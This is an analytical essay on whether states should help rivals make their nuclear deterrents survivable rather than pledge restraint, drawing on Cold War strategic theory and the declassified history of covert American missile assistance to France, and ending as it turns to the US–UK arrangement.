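# Helping other states secure their nuclear deterrents instead of promising restraint

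## Why a state might want help rather than a promise

A government with nuclear weapons may come to fear that a rival's technology could destroy or disable them before they could be used. A rival that wants to calm this fear can make a restraint pledge, which is a promise not to use, or not to build, a capability that could disarm another state. Or it can offer survivability assistance, which makes another state's nuclear forces, warning or command links harder to destroy or disable. Such assistance has precedents, though it sounds perverse because the helper may be strengthening weapons aimed at its own cities. The United States helped France and Britain with their nuclear forces and shared methods of weapon security with Moscow, but it kept its weapon locks from China and Pakistan.

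Few states could receive such help. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) note in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that nine countries have nuclear weapons, and the arms control agreements that earlier governments built over decades have collapsed. A state worried about its arsenal today has fewer treaties to rely on than it had a generation ago.

### What lets a force strike back

A state can own nuclear weapons and still lack second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with them after absorbing an attack. Albert Wohlstetter (1958) made this point in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* while working at the RAND Corporation, an American defence research institute. A journalist had argued that ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers would deter even a Soviet Union with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter replied that this assumed the bombers would survive. Even if they were kept at ten separate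 sites, in shelters strong enough to stand anywhere outside the bomb crater, each would have about one chance in a million of surviving the attack. Strategists call an attack on an opponent's nuclear forces, as opposed to its cities or industry, a counterforce attack.

The parts of a nuclear force resist counterforce in different ways. Missile submarines survive because an enemy cannot find them. A silo, the underground shaft that houses a land-based missile, sits at a known spot, so its safety depends on how much blast it can withstand and how accurately the enemy can shoot. Launchers on trucks or trains rely on movement, since an attacker must know where they are when its warheads land. Warning radars and satellites give bombers time to take off and leaders time to think. Command links carry the order to retaliate, and a submarine that does not receive it will not fire. The warning systems,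 the command links and the people who run them are together called nuclear command and control, through which leaders receive warning and order or forbid nuclear use.

Wohlstetter listed six hurdles for any retaliatory force. It must operate in peacetime at a bearable cost and without accidents or false alarms. It must then survive the attack, make and transmit the decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get through the defences there, and destroy its targets despite shelters or evacuation. The attacker can, within limits, concentrate on whichever hurdle the defender is least able to clear. A state with excellent submarines therefore still has a fragile deterrent if it relies on one vulnerable radio station to send them orders.

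### Why a rival's weakness is dangerous to both sides

A nuclear balance is stable only when neither side can strike first and destroy the other's ability to strike back. The economist Thomas Schelling gave this standard definition in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960). He compared an unstable balance to a gunfight in the Old West. Either man can kill the other, so whoever draws first has the advantage, and each knows that the other knows it. If both could count on living long enough to shoot back accurately, neither would gain by drawing first.

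Fear can therefore produce a war that nobody wanted, because each side has to worry that the other will attack out of fear of being attacked. In a RAND paper, *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), Schelling asked whether a small initial chance of attack could grow between two fully rational players as each takes account of the other's fear. He later analysed alert systems in the book. Let R be the chance that a state's warning system recognises a real attack, and B the chance that it produces a false alarm and so an unprovoked launch. A more sensitive system raises both. When one state raises R to protect itself, its higher B makes it more dangerous to its neighbour, who then has reason to raise its own R, and B with it. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each state's choice is sensible on its own but both end up worse off than if they had agreed on less sensitive systems.

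A state can therefore have a selfish interest in the security of its enemy's weapons. Schelling and Morton Halperin built much of their *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961) on shared interests of this kind. The political scientist Robert Jervis, in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* (1991), quotes them as calling the advantage of starting a war the "most mischievous character of today's strategic weapons". Jervis also cautions that early writers on arms control rarely said outright that the United States would be safer if Soviet forces were hard to destroy, though their logic implied it. Schelling came as close as almost anyone in half a sentence of his 1960 book, where he suggests survivability assistance between enemies. He remarks that the richer side may prefer to finance improvements in the other's alert system, because a poor one leaves the rival insecure or prone to false alarm.

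The proposal did not depend on goodwill. In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (1960, reprinted 2005), Schelling argued that open distrust might even make agreement easier. He compared the standoff between two retaliatory forces to an exchange of hostages. Each population is exposed to the other side's retaliation, and this restrains both governments. On this view, a weapon that can devastate a city but cannot target enemy missiles has some merit, because it gives its owner no reason to shoot first.

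There are serious objections to helping a rival secure its nuclear force. During the Cold War the United States had promised to defend Western Europe, and some strategists thought the promise was credible only if Washington could threaten to use nuclear weapons first and limit the Soviet reply. A secure Soviet force would weaken that threat. It might also free Moscow to fight smaller wars, a problem the political scientist Glenn Snyder called the stability-instability paradox. Jervis answers that small wars can escalate whatever leaders intend, and that this risk deters even when both arsenals are secure. But governments mostly go to war over territory, dominance or ideology, and Jervis finds it hard to name a single war that both sides would have called off immediately after it began. Protecting a rival's missiles doesn't settle these disputes, and an aggressive rival may feel safer pursuing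 them.

Even so, one of Jervis's criticisms of the early theory strengthens the case for help. He argued that it focused on the hours of a crisis and neglected the longer run. A state that expects its position to get much worse may fight now, even if striking first would give it only a slight advantage. A government that thinks its deterrent will be worthless in ten years is in that situation, and helping it keep the deterrent effective removes one reason to fight early.

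### What a promise leaves in place

A promise of restraint addresses the same fear but leaves in place the capability that caused it. A state that pledges not to use its sensors and missiles for a disarming strike still has them, and the other side's planners must still count them. A pledge never to use nuclear weapons first is the clearest example. An essay in The New York Review of Books objected that a joint American and Soviet pledge of this kind would be unenforceable and would require nothing of the two governments beyond making it. A pledge not to build the capability at all goes further, but it requires inspectors, and engineers who know how to build the capability can usually return to it.

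A state may also not discover that a promise has been broken until it is too late to respond. Schelling encountered this problem when he considered an agreement to make alert systems less sensitive. Inspectors cannot verify how readily a government will launch, because that depends on decisions it has not yet made. If the agreement fails, it fails through war, and Schelling remarked that recriminations and damage suits are then out of the question. A promise not to disarm another state has the same problem, because the first clear evidence of bad faith could be the attack itself.

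Governments also change, and a new one may regard its predecessor's promise as a mistake. The best-known recent example is the Budapest Memorandum. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads remained in Ukraine, the third-largest such stock in the world, according to Snopes' *Did Ukraine Give Up Its Nuclear Power Through the Budapest Memorandum?* (2022). Ukraine agreed to give them up and to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most countries forswear nuclear weapons. According to OSA Archivum's *Nuclear Disarmament and the Budapest Memorandum*, Ukraine's parliament specified that the law on joining would take effect only once the nuclear powers had given Ukraine security guarantees in a proper international document.

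Russia, Britain and the United States signed that document with Ukraine on 5 December 1994. The United Nations' text, *Memorandum on security assurances in connection with Ukraine's accession to the Treaty* (1994), has six short points. The three powers undertook to respect Ukraine's independence and existing borders, to refrain from the threat or use of force against it, and to refrain from economic coercion. They also repeated an existing commitment not to use nuclear weapons against NPT members without such weapons, except in response to an attack made in alliance with a nuclear power. The remedies are much weaker than these commitments. The signatories would seek action by the UN Security Council, where Russia holds a veto, if Ukraine suffered aggression, or a threat of it, "in which nuclear weapons are used". For any other question about the commitments, they agreed to consult. Russia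 annexed Crimea in 2014 and began a full invasion of Ukraine in February 2022.

Russia gave Ukraine a written assurance, signed at the highest level and precise about borders, then disregarded it, and the text gave Ukraine no means of its own to resist. This applies to the states discussed here, though their situation differs in two ways. Ukraine received its assurances for surrendering its nuclear weapons, whereas these states would keep theirs, and Russia attacked Ukraine with conventional forces, not with a disarming strike against a nuclear force.

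Pledges still have merits. They require few resources and no sharing of secrets. Any state can receive one, including the great majority that have no nuclear force to protect. A government that breaks a public pledge also damages its reputation, and other governments can coordinate their response around the breach, though Ukraine's experience suggests that a determined leader may accept these consequences.

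Restraint can even hold for a time without a signed agreement. In 1960, Schelling pointed to the pause in nuclear testing that Washington and Moscow were then observing without a formal agreement or inspection rights. Each side refrained because it expected that if it tested, the other would too. Schelling thought that simple, total limits would last longer in such arrangements than selective ones, since both sides can see what is prohibited. The pause lasted until the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961. However, nuclear tests are easy to detect and a rival can respond with tests of its own, whereas a state that has lost its deterrent cannot respond in kind.

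A strengthened silo stays strong when the helper's government changes, so the recipient no longer depends on the helper's intentions. But the value of the help still depends on technology not changing too much. Schelling warned that a friendly warning satellite could turn out a year later to be an excellent targeting aid for a surprise attacker, and that any scheme based on detailed strategic analysis may go out of date before the parties have agreed on it.

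Artificial intelligence has revived the choice between promises and help because it could speed up the science of finding and disabling nuclear forces while hiding that progress from outsiders. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), in *AI and International Security*, a paper from the AI company OpenAI, note that three NATO countries and Russia rely heavily for deterrence on submarines that are hard to detect. They add that a rival may find it essentially impossible to see from outside what a state has discovered inside a data centre, which makes a pledge harder to check. It is uncertain whether this danger will materialise. Brookings' *AI below the waterline* (2026) judges that physics, for now, keeps the seas far from transparent, and Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, think that arsenals built on simple, unnetworked technology may prove quite resistant.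 But Goldstein and Salib also warn that fear alone could do harm, since governments might let lower-ranking officers order a launch or build "dead hand" systems that fire automatically. The problem is sharpest for a restraining state, one that agrees to forgo or limit the development of frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day), because it would give up a possible means of defence while others kept theirs.

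### Five kinds of help

Assistance can take several forms, and they differ in whom they protect.

| Kind of help | What the helper might provide | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Advice or parts that make missiles and warheads work as designed | The retaliatory strike functions |
| Hardening and concealment | Stronger silos, shielded electronics, quieter submarines | More of the force survives an attack |
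| Penetration of defences | Decoys, or warheads that withstand an interceptor's effects | Surviving weapons reach their targets |
| Warning | Radar or satellite data, better sensors | Leaders learn of a real attack and dismiss a false one |
| Control against unauthorised use | Coded locks, guarded storage, vetting of staff | Nobody fires or steals a weapon without orders |

Hardening means making missiles, warheads, silos or electronics able to withstand nuclear effects or other attack. It also helps with penetration, because a warhead that can survive a nearby nuclear burst is harder for a defender to stop. In terms of Wohlstetter's hurdles, hardening and concealment help a force survive attack, penetration aids help it get through the enemy's defences, and reliability matters throughout the flight. Warning supports the decision to retaliate, and control belongs to the peacetime hurdle,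 which concerns accidents and unauthorised acts.

Reliability, hardening, concealment and penetration aids all protect a nuclear force, or its effect, from an enemy, while control makes the force less dangerous to the world. The best-known control device is the permissive action link (PAL), a coded lock that prevents a nuclear weapon from being armed without authorisation. Control is the easiest kind of help to defend in public because almost every government has an interest in other states' weapons having such locks, but a lock does not keep a missile from being destroyed in its silo. Warning serves both purposes, since better detection of real attacks protects the force and fewer false alarms protect everybody else. However, Schelling noted that some technical improvements could lead a state to choose a higher rate of false alarms than before, so better warning technology does not always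 bring both benefits.

Some of this help would also serve an aggressor. Reliable missiles and warheads that penetrate defences are as useful in a first strike as in a second. Silos and hiding places chiefly benefit a state that expects to be hit, but the distinction is not always clear. Schelling observed that one could see missile submarines as especially good at surviving or at getting close for an attack without warning. A cautious helper would therefore want to know how the recipient plans to operate what it receives.

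One kind of help can also make another more necessary. Wohlstetter warned that the risk of accidents is greater when forces survive by dispersing widely and delegating control far down the chain of command. A state that takes advice on dispersing its launchers may therefore need better locks, and a helper that gives the advice without the locks could leave the world less safe than before.

### The arithmetic of survival

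A simple formula shows how much protection can buy. Suppose a state has n weapon units, such as submarines, and an attack destroys each one with probability d. If the fate of each unit is independent of the others, the chance that all of them are lost is d multiplied by itself n times, or d^n. The chance that at least one survives is therefore

1 − d^n.

If a state has two submarines at sea and the enemy has an even chance of destroying each (d = 0.5), the probability that at least one survives is 1 − 0.25, or 75%. If outside help with quieting and concealment lowers d to 0.1, that probability rises to 1 − 0.01, or 99%. To get the same result by building more boats, with d still at 0.5, the state would need seven at sea. For a small nuclear power, advice that makes each boat harder to find could be worth more than any fleet it can afford. At the opposite extreme, each of Wohlstetter's ten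 bombers has one chance in a million of surviving, so the probability that even one survives is only about one in a hundred thousand, and doubling their number would hardly matter.

Larger forces need a different measure because their owners want many weapons to survive an attack. Schelling, in *The Strategy of Conflict*, supposed that a state needs 100 surviving missiles to deter, and that each enemy missile has a 50-50 chance of knocking out one of the state's missiles. Against a force of 200, the attacker must fire just over 200 missiles to bring the survivors below 100. Against 400 it must fire more than 800, and against 800 more than 2,400. The number of missiles the attacker needs grows faster than the defender's arsenal. States with a few dozen launchers benefit little from this effect, which gives them more reason to care about d.

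Independence is often a poor assumption. Two submarines may share a home port, a design flaw or a radio link, and a new kind of sensor that finds one will probably find the other. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a common failure removes both submarines, and that otherwise each has an independent chance of being lost, at the improved value of d = 0.1. The chance that at least one survives is then 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89%, and adding more submarines with the same weakness cannot raise it above 90%.

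## Covert American help to the French nuclear force

France had a few submarines and one field of missile silos, the kind of small force that fares worst under this arithmetic. The United States spent most of the 1960s trying to hinder that force. In the 1970s it secretly helped France make the force more reliable and harder to destroy, and it rationed the help to keep influence over Paris. Most of the evidence comes from declassified American papers, so the French side is known largely through what American notetakers wrote down.

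### From embargo to limited help

Presidents Kennedy and Johnson opposed an independent French deterrent. They feared that the further spread of nuclear weapons would make the United States more likely to be drawn into a nuclear war, according to the French strategist Bruno Tertrais in WMD Junction's *US-French Nuclear Cooperation* (2011). The White House made this opposition a standing order in *National Security Action Memorandum No. 294* (April 1964). The memorandum barred information exchanges, equipment sales, joint research and company deals that could significantly affect the timing, quality or cost of French warheads or delivery systems. It also barred anything that would mark the United States as a major supplier.

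The embargo was incomplete. In 1961 Kennedy's government agreed to share some classified information on training, military planning, protection against nuclear effects and the operation of delivery systems, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Shared A-Secrets With France*. Washington suspended the agreement in 1966, after President Charles de Gaulle took French forces out of NATO's military command. *Letter From Secretary of State Rusk* shows that Dean Rusk, Johnson's secretary of state, also wanted to approve a French request for 63 kilograms of uranium-235 under a 1959 agreement. He thought the uranium would matter little to the French programme, while refusing it would look like breaking a commitment.

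Richard Nixon reversed the policy. According to Tertrais, his administration decided that since it could not stop the French programme, it might as well take a stake in it. In April 1969 Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, told the British defence minister that France had not asked for help, according to the Wilson Center's *French Nuclear History*, a collection of declassified papers. That month Nixon also ordered a study of military relations with France, including options for nuclear weapons cooperation (National Security Council, *National Security Study Memorandum 47*, 1969). Washington was therefore already considering cooperation when France made a direct request to the Pentagon, which Kissinger's staff reported to him in January 1970.

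The French asked for help with ballistic missiles. In *Assistance to the French Ballistic Missile Program*, Kissinger's aide Helmut Sonnenfeldt (1970) worried about two items on their list: star-tracking navigation equipment and support from American contractors. A year later, in *Decisions on Military Cooperation with France*, he still recommended "a minimal response" (Sonnenfeldt 1971).

Nixon's decision of March 1971, set out in *National Security Decision Memorandum 103, 'Military Cooperation with France'* (Wilson Center, 1971), loosened controls on computer exports and offered limited technical help with missiles, but only where it would not endanger American security or "provide France with a distinct new capability". A companion order, number 104, covered nuclear safety. In November John Foster, the Pentagon's research director, and Jean Blancard, the senior French armaments official,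 agreed on the working rules. The Americans would discuss only missiles that France already had, and would answer only the questions the French asked. Each government would use a single point of contact, and engineers from private industry would not take part.

### Repairs to missiles and submarines

By early 1973 the programme had dealt mainly with the reliability of French missiles. In *US-French Relations*, Defense Secretary Melvin Laird told Nixon that American help with propulsion, hydraulic and electrical systems, ignition safety, materials, testing and quality control had saved France appreciable time and money. Later that year Foster described the repairs in a meeting with the French, which is recorded in the State Department Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*.

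One of them directly affected the submarines' chances of survival. A missile submarine has to know its own position to aim, and underwater it relies on gyroscopes to track that position. If the French gyroscopes drifted, the submarine had to surface to take a sighting from the stars, which made it far easier to find. Foster thought the exchanges had fixed this. The repair counted as reliability work, but it also lowered d in the survival formula, the chance that an attacker destroys each boat.

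American advice also helped French technicians bond solid propellant to the missile case. Propellant that comes away from the case can burn unevenly or burst the motor. The tanks that held high-pressure nitrogen were corroding, and there had been problems with electrical connectors and hydraulics. The French had also worried that a missile might launch by accident inside the submarine, as the Americans had once worried about their own. Foster believed that the tank and accidental-launch problems were solved and that the exchanges had helped with the rest.

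Hardening was more difficult. Foster explained that a nuclear explosion in space can upset a missile's electronics 1,000 miles away by driving electric currents through them. One French warhead exploding over the Soviet Union might disable the French missile following it. Engineers can protect against this only after tests show them what to protect, and the two sides had barely started testing.

In 1972 French officials asked for help with decoys and with hardening re-entry vehicles, the shells that carry warheads back through the atmosphere. They also asked for information on Soviet missile defences. The Pentagon first told them this was outside the agreed limits. On 9 March 1973 Kissinger widened those limits on Nixon's behalf in *US Assistance to the French Missile Program*. The Pentagon could now describe and sell small simulators, machines that reproduce some nuclear effects without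 an explosion. It could also share general methods for hardening missiles, re-entry vehicles and silos, and tell France what it knew about Soviet interceptors, which France needed to know to judge how many warheads or decoys it required. Blancard said the information would be used first in the third group of land-based missiles, and later in the two existing groups.

### The talks of 1973

An interagency study that spring raised doubts about going further. Denis Clift summarised them for the White House in *SRG Meeting on NSSM 175 Response*: French motives were unclear, a later French government might be unreliable, Britain and West Germany might object, and Congress was known to be hostile. Nixon went ahead anyway, offering President Georges Pompidou help with the French nuclear programme at a summit in Iceland on 1 June. He said the offer carried no "political price, with nothing attached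 to it".

The French defence minister, Robert Galley, came to Washington in secret on 27 July. According to the White House's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1973), he said that only five people in France, including his wife, knew where he was. Galley wanted the United States to bring French missiles and warheads up to the level of Poseidon, then the newest American submarine missile, within about 18 months. Without help, he said, France would take until 1982 to reach the technology the Americans had in 1969, and by then Soviet defences would have made it obsolete.

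Kissinger replied that a failed French programme might push France into neutralism. He also saw an advantage in sharing knowledge instead of promising to produce missiles. France would keep the progress it had made even if a later administration ended the cooperation, whereas a promise of missiles would depend on continued production.

In private Kissinger was less generous. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* for an August planning meeting at the Pentagon records him calling the French programme a "totally cynical exercise". He wanted France's help in dividing the European allies, with whom Washington was having serious disputes. He therefore wanted to show Galley something that looked like a step forward but gave him nothing yet. Foster warned that the French turned even careful words into an implied commitment. Yet Kissinger also said at the meeting that he wanted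 to be helpful, and that if France was going to build a deterrent, it ought to be a good one.

Galley next met Kissinger at San Clemente, Nixon's retreat in California, where they argued over multiple warheads. A missile with multiple re-entry vehicles (MRV) scatters several warheads around one target. A missile with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRV) can send each warhead to a different one. Kissinger thought that a deterrent force needed MRVs to overwhelm the defence, and that the main advantage of MIRVs was accuracy, which a country needs for attacking silos. Galley objected that MIRVs also help a purely retaliatory force, because they arrive on different paths and so are harder to intercept. Foster considered MIRVs a more complicated way of doing the same job as MRVs, and Kissinger asked for a joint numerical analysis.

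Their disagreement was partly political, because the United States was negotiating arms limits with Moscow. Kissinger said that giving France MIRVs would affect relations with the Soviet Union, and that he had to assume the cooperation would eventually become known. He was less concerned about helping France speed up its own design.

### Thirty-eight missiles against eighteen silos

At San Clemente, Kissinger also gave Galley an American estimate that 38 Soviet SS-11 intercontinental missiles could destroy France's land-based missiles with 95% probability unless France obtained tactical warning (notice of an attack already on its way).

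He did not explain the calculation, but it is possible to reconstruct one. France then had two groups of missiles in service on the Plateau d'Albion in Provence. Each had nine silos, which makes 18 targets. Two missiles per silo comes to 36, and the other two may have been spares or meant for the launch-control posts. Let p be the chance that one missile destroys the silo at which it is aimed. If the two missiles succeed or fail independently, the silo survives only when both fail, so the chance that the pair destroys it is

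1 − (1 − p)^2.

The 95% could refer to each silo or to the whole force. If it refers to each silo, (1 − p)^2 equals 0.05 and p is about 0.78. The chance of destroying all 18 is then 0.95^18, or about 40%, and on average 0.9 of a silo would survive. If the attacker has a 95% chance of destroying all 18 together, the chance of destroying each silo must be 0.95^(1/18), or about 0.997, and p must be about 0.95.

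Kissinger's reference to removing the land-based forces fits the higher figure. But the SS-11 was inaccurate, and even 0.78 would be hard for it to achieve. France would have a 60% chance of keeping at least one missile on the lower figure and a 5% chance on the higher one.

Stronger silos could change the result considerably. Analysts often assume that a warhead destroys a silo if it lands within a certain distance, the lethal radius. In the usual model of missile accuracy, halving this radius raises a missile's chance of failing from 1 − p to the fourth root of 1 − p. If p is 0.78, the chance of failing rises from 0.22 to 0.69, and the same 36 missiles would leave between eight and nine silos standing. If p is 0.95, they would leave about four. But to halve the lethal radius, a silo would need to withstand about eight times the pressure, because blast pressure close to an explosion falls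 roughly with the cube of distance.

Early warning was another way to protect the French missiles, since they could be launched before an attack hit their silos. Galley said that early warning was the one thing France could not manage itself. At the August meeting Foster had suggested two solutions. France could build its own radar, a project he expected it to abandon because of the cost, or the United States could give France the readout from American warning satellites. He thought the satellite link might be offered to all of NATO. Kissinger would not agree to the link and wanted only to mention that it might be available.

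Officials had included early warning in their September list of possible areas for cooperation, but Ford's 1975 orders did not include a satellite link. Such a link would have made France less independent than the other help did, since a repaired gyroscope, for example, needed nothing further from the United States. Washington could have cut off the warning data at any time, including in a crisis. If France had relied on the data to decide whether to launch its missiles, an American false alarm could have led it to launch by mistake.

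### Negative guidance and the law

France most wanted help with warheads, which American law tightly restricted. The way round this was negative guidance, which means telling another state's engineers which of their ideas are wrong without giving them a design. Galley had raised the possibility in July, saying that guidelines would be useful even without technology. General Vernon Walters, the deputy director of the CIA, who was interpreting, put it as "Show us the deadends." At San Clemente, Kissinger compared the method to a seminar in which the French would present three possibilities and the Americans would tell them that one was wrong and another too complicated.

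The Atomic Energy Act restricts the sharing of Restricted Data, which includes nuclear weapon designs. Before sharing such data with an ally, the president had to determine that doing so posed no unreasonable risk and that the ally was making substantial and material contributions to the common defence. France's contribution was questionable because it had left NATO's military command, and the congressional committee on atomic energy was likely to notice. Defense Secretary James Schlesinger went through these conditions with Galley on 24 September 1973. He added that the limits set by the Non-Proliferation Treaty were unclear, and that critics might object if France tested a weapon in the atmosphere after receiving American advice.

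Schlesinger thought that negative guidance could probably avoid the legal issue, though he called it delicate. According to minutes attached to a note from Brent Scowcroft (1973), *Memorandum From the President's Deputy Assistant for National Security Affairs (Scowcroft)*, Galley said France's first need was to choose among three approaches to the primary, the fission stage that sets off a thermonuclear weapon. He offered to show the Americans all of France's atomic data in return for advice. Scowcroft told Kissinger that this was the most urgent French need and would save France the most time and money, but that the Pentagon was uneasy about proceeding without a formal presidential decision.

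The legal distinction between ruling out a design and naming the right one can make little practical difference. If France has three candidate designs and an American expert rules out two of them, the French know which to build. The distinction matters more when none of the candidates works, because the expert can reject all three without revealing the right answer. Negative guidance therefore helps most when a state has already done much of the work.

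The American help also had to be hidden inside France, where engineers would wonder why their superiors had suddenly become so sure. Galley planned to present American advice as French reflections on the year's test results. He also suggested telling his people that France had a good intelligence service, and Sonnenfeldt joked that the Americans would have to catch a few French spies and put them on trial.

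It is unclear how much guidance on warheads France received. Tertrais thinks the declassified papers confirm that Washington used the method, which former president Valéry Giscard d'Estaing had mentioned in his 1991 memoirs. But in autumn 1973 Schlesinger was waiting to hear from Kissinger before going further, and the written orders of 1975 excluded Restricted Data.

### The slowdown of 1974

France and the United States quarrelled over the Middle East war of October 1973 and then over energy policy. In March 1974, after the Washington Energy Conference, the Pentagon official John Walsh reported in *Missile Cooperation With France* that the United States had not begun work in any of the six new areas of cooperation discussed with Galley. Only the work authorised a year earlier was continuing.

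Walsh feared that business as usual would teach the French that "recalcitrance is cost-free, and even has its rewards". He considered suspending all the projects, but preferred to withhold only the new ones and warn that the existing ones were at risk. He thought this would keep a further threat in reserve and give de Gaulle's followers no grounds to complain of American unreliability. Schlesinger's military assistant preferred to stop everything. Within days the Pentagon had a plan to hold off new initiatives and freeze or slow the rest.

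Walsh also saw why the pressure might fail. French engineers knew how valuable the help was, but he doubted that French politicians did. Hard-headed officials in Paris assumed that the United States was helping the French force to serve its own interests, and that France therefore owed nothing in return.

### Ford's terms

Gerald Ford, who became president in August 1974, agreed with Giscard that December to expand the programme. The French sent a long list of requests in January. Soon afterwards, Kissinger told Ford that "we want to get something for it", and Ford suggested French help on energy, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*. In February Kissinger told Schlesinger that they had to "dribble this out", so that Washington would seem generous while keeping its hold over the French. Schlesinger agreed to spread the help over at least a year.

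In June 1975 Kissinger advised Ford, in *Cooperation Programs with the French*, to leave out anything that would need congressional approval or could expose sensitive American designs or intelligence. Ford signed the resulting order on 23 June. In *Missile Cooperation with France*, he stated that the programme's purpose was to make French strategic missiles more operable and reliable and to reduce their nuclear vulnerability. This is a plain description of survivability assistance. The order set separate limits for each subject it covered.

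| Subject | What Ford allowed | What Ford barred |
|---|---|---|
| Missile engineering | Basic design, guidance, propellants, reliability, flight testing and hardening, now including the new M-4 submarine missile | Exposing French re-entry vehicle parts to nuclear tests in Nevada |
| Multiple warheads | Release mechanisms that spread warheads enough to give Soviet interceptors separate aim points | Anything useful for MIRVs, including more flexible spacing and targeting |
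| Getting through defences | Decoy technology and an update on Soviet missile defences | Details of the devices on American missiles |
| Vulnerability to attack | Possible Soviet attacks, including on command links, and ways to assess French weaknesses | Specifics of American anti-submarine and silo-destroying capabilities, Soviet weak points, and American missile procedures and weaknesses |
| Reducing that vulnerability | Limited exchanges on quieter submarines, submarine tactics and harder silos | The same specifics |
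| Warheads | Basic knowledge of how materials behave | Restricted Data |

The best advice on hiding submarines comes from someone who knows how to find them, and the United States had worked hard on finding them. But if American officers told France how quiet a submarine must be to escape detection, they would also reveal how well the American navy could hear. Any helper would face this difficulty. Ford let the officers discuss remedies but not give France the figures it would need to judge whether a remedy was enough. He treated multiple warheads similarly, allowing help with penetrating a defence, which a retaliating force needs, but not with hitting several separate targets.

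In a companion order, *National Security Decision Memorandum 299*, Kissinger passed on Ford's decision to allow technical help with France's underground nuclear tests. The help was meant to make those tests safer and to encourage France to stop testing in the atmosphere. The order ruled out sharing Restricted Data, and the United States would not test any French device.

Even after permission had been given, Schlesinger planned no action on submarine quieting or tactics in a draft reply that July (*Missile Cooperation with France*). He thought these subjects too sensitive and wanted to delay for as long as possible. Help with them may have been the most valuable item of all for a country whose deterrent depended on a few submarines. Giscard complained to Ford on 1 August that the talks were moving very slowly, and Kissinger agreed that there was "footdragging".

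The Nevada ban also led to a plan to test French materials without France's knowledge. The Pentagon already held samples of French re-entry materials, and a test in October 1975 would produce the kind of X-rays the French most needed to check them against. No similar test was due for at least four years. In *Cooperation with France*, two advisers, Lodal and Sonnenfeldt, recommended exposing the samples without telling the French or giving them the results, and Kissinger approved. They warned him that the secret would be hard to keep, because France needed only a simple confirmation that its materials were acceptable, which an enthusiastic Pentagon official could easily give. By May 1976 Ford had decided to tell Giscard about the test.

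### Disclosure

In 1985, the two governments extended the 1961 agreement to cover classified information on the safety, security and reliability of nuclear activities and installations. Tertrais thinks the change also brought the cooperation into line with American law. The governments updated the agreement in 1996 as they prepared for a ban on nuclear testing, but the details of that phase remain secret. Tertrais says the missile help always went from the United States to France, while the later nuclear exchanges went in both directions.

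Richard Ullman, a Princeton professor, made the programme public in *Foreign Policy* in May 1989. He had conducted more than 100 interviews over two years, according to Stars and Stripes' *Nuke dealings go way back, DOD confirms* (1989). He reported that the two countries had also shared targeting information so that their bombs would not interfere with one another over the Soviet Union. The Pentagon confirmed that the United States had helped improve the survivability of French strategic missiles and their command and control systems.

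Ullman also argued that the assistance had "almost certainly" broken the law. A 1958 amendment to the Atomic Energy Act had implicitly limited this kind of nuclear cooperation to Britain. The White House denied any violation and traced the exchanges to the 1961 agreement. The Los Angeles Times supported the White House's position, adding that Kennedy had asked Congress that year to permit exchanges with France. Ullman conceded that much of the technology was unclassified and that the exchanges had mostly avoided weapon design.

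The White House has the better argument on whether the missile work was legal. Nixon's and Ford's officials kept checking what would require involving Congress, and they wrote their orders to avoid it. The legality of the warhead guidance is more doubtful, because the Pentagon had hesitated to give it without a presidential decision. Tertrais concludes that Washington may have violated the spirit of the law on some issues, and at times perhaps its letter.

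### The price and the value

Nixon's assurance that there were no political conditions did not last a year. Before the Iceland summit, Laird had already advised that any further help should depend on French cooperation on other matters, chiefly American claims for the cost of moving US forces out of France in 1966, though he did not want anyone to present this to the French as an explicit bargain. Late in 1974 France offered $100 million to settle the claims and Ford accepted, according to the Office of the Historian's *France, 1973–1976*. The offer came in the same season as the expansion of the missile programme, but the timing alone does not prove that one was given in return for the other.

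American leverage looks weak on other issues. When Giscard asked about buying a powerful American computer, Ford and Kissinger hinted that it might be possible "in conjunction with a foreign policy success". Lodal and Sonnenfeldt doubted that a single computer could significantly change French policy on nuclear exports. Washington also could not take back what French engineers had already learned, so its influence always depended on help it had not yet given. That gave it a reason to leave some of France's weaknesses unrepaired. Donald Rumsfeld, who had recently succeeded Schlesinger, made this reasoning explicit in *Cooperation with France* in May 1976, suggesting that restraint in helping might be an incentive for closer military cooperation.

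Leverage does not fully explain the help. Kissinger could have kept the French hoping without giving them anything, yet the early repairs were real and both sides thought they worked. He told both French and American officials that France could become neutralist if its programme failed. The Americans also wanted a stronger Western deterrent against Moscow and, as Tertrais notes, a better view of what France was building. They had little reason to fear the force they were strengthening, because France was an ally and its missiles were aimed at their own main enemy. Still, Rumsfeld worried that communists might enter a future French government and that French strategy might start a nuclear war early.

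Rumsfeld estimated that timely help could save France up to three to five years, and considerable expense, on technology it would eventually develop alone. Tertrais likewise finds no public evidence that Washington ever supplied a warhead design or anything else France could not have produced itself. Galley had hoped American help would bring the weapons France expected in 1984 forward to 1978 or 1979. But the M-4, the first French submarine missile with multiple warheads, entered service in 1985, and the land-based missile France deployed in 1980 still carried only one warhead. American help may have prevented further delays or made the programme cheaper, but it did not deliver the new weapons as early as Galley had hoped.

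## American missiles for the British deterrent

In 1964, American officials were refusing France any significant nuclear help but were already selling Britain the missiles for an entire submarine force. The American and British governments had published the terms. The arrangement has lasted more than sixty years and is far more extensive than the secret advice to France. It has given Britain a force that is hard to destroy but that Britain can't maintain alone.

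### The treaties of 1958 and 1963

British scientists helped develop the first atomic bombs, but Congress ended the partnership in 1946 with the Atomic Energy Act. Britain then built its own weapons. Washington agreed to share secrets again only after Britain had tested a thermonuclear bomb, and the two countries signed the Mutual Defence Agreement in 1958. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Explanatory Memorandum on the Amendment to the Agreement*, the treaty covers atomic information and material, submarine reactor technology and the supply of non-nuclear components. It does not allow either side to hand over complete weapons.

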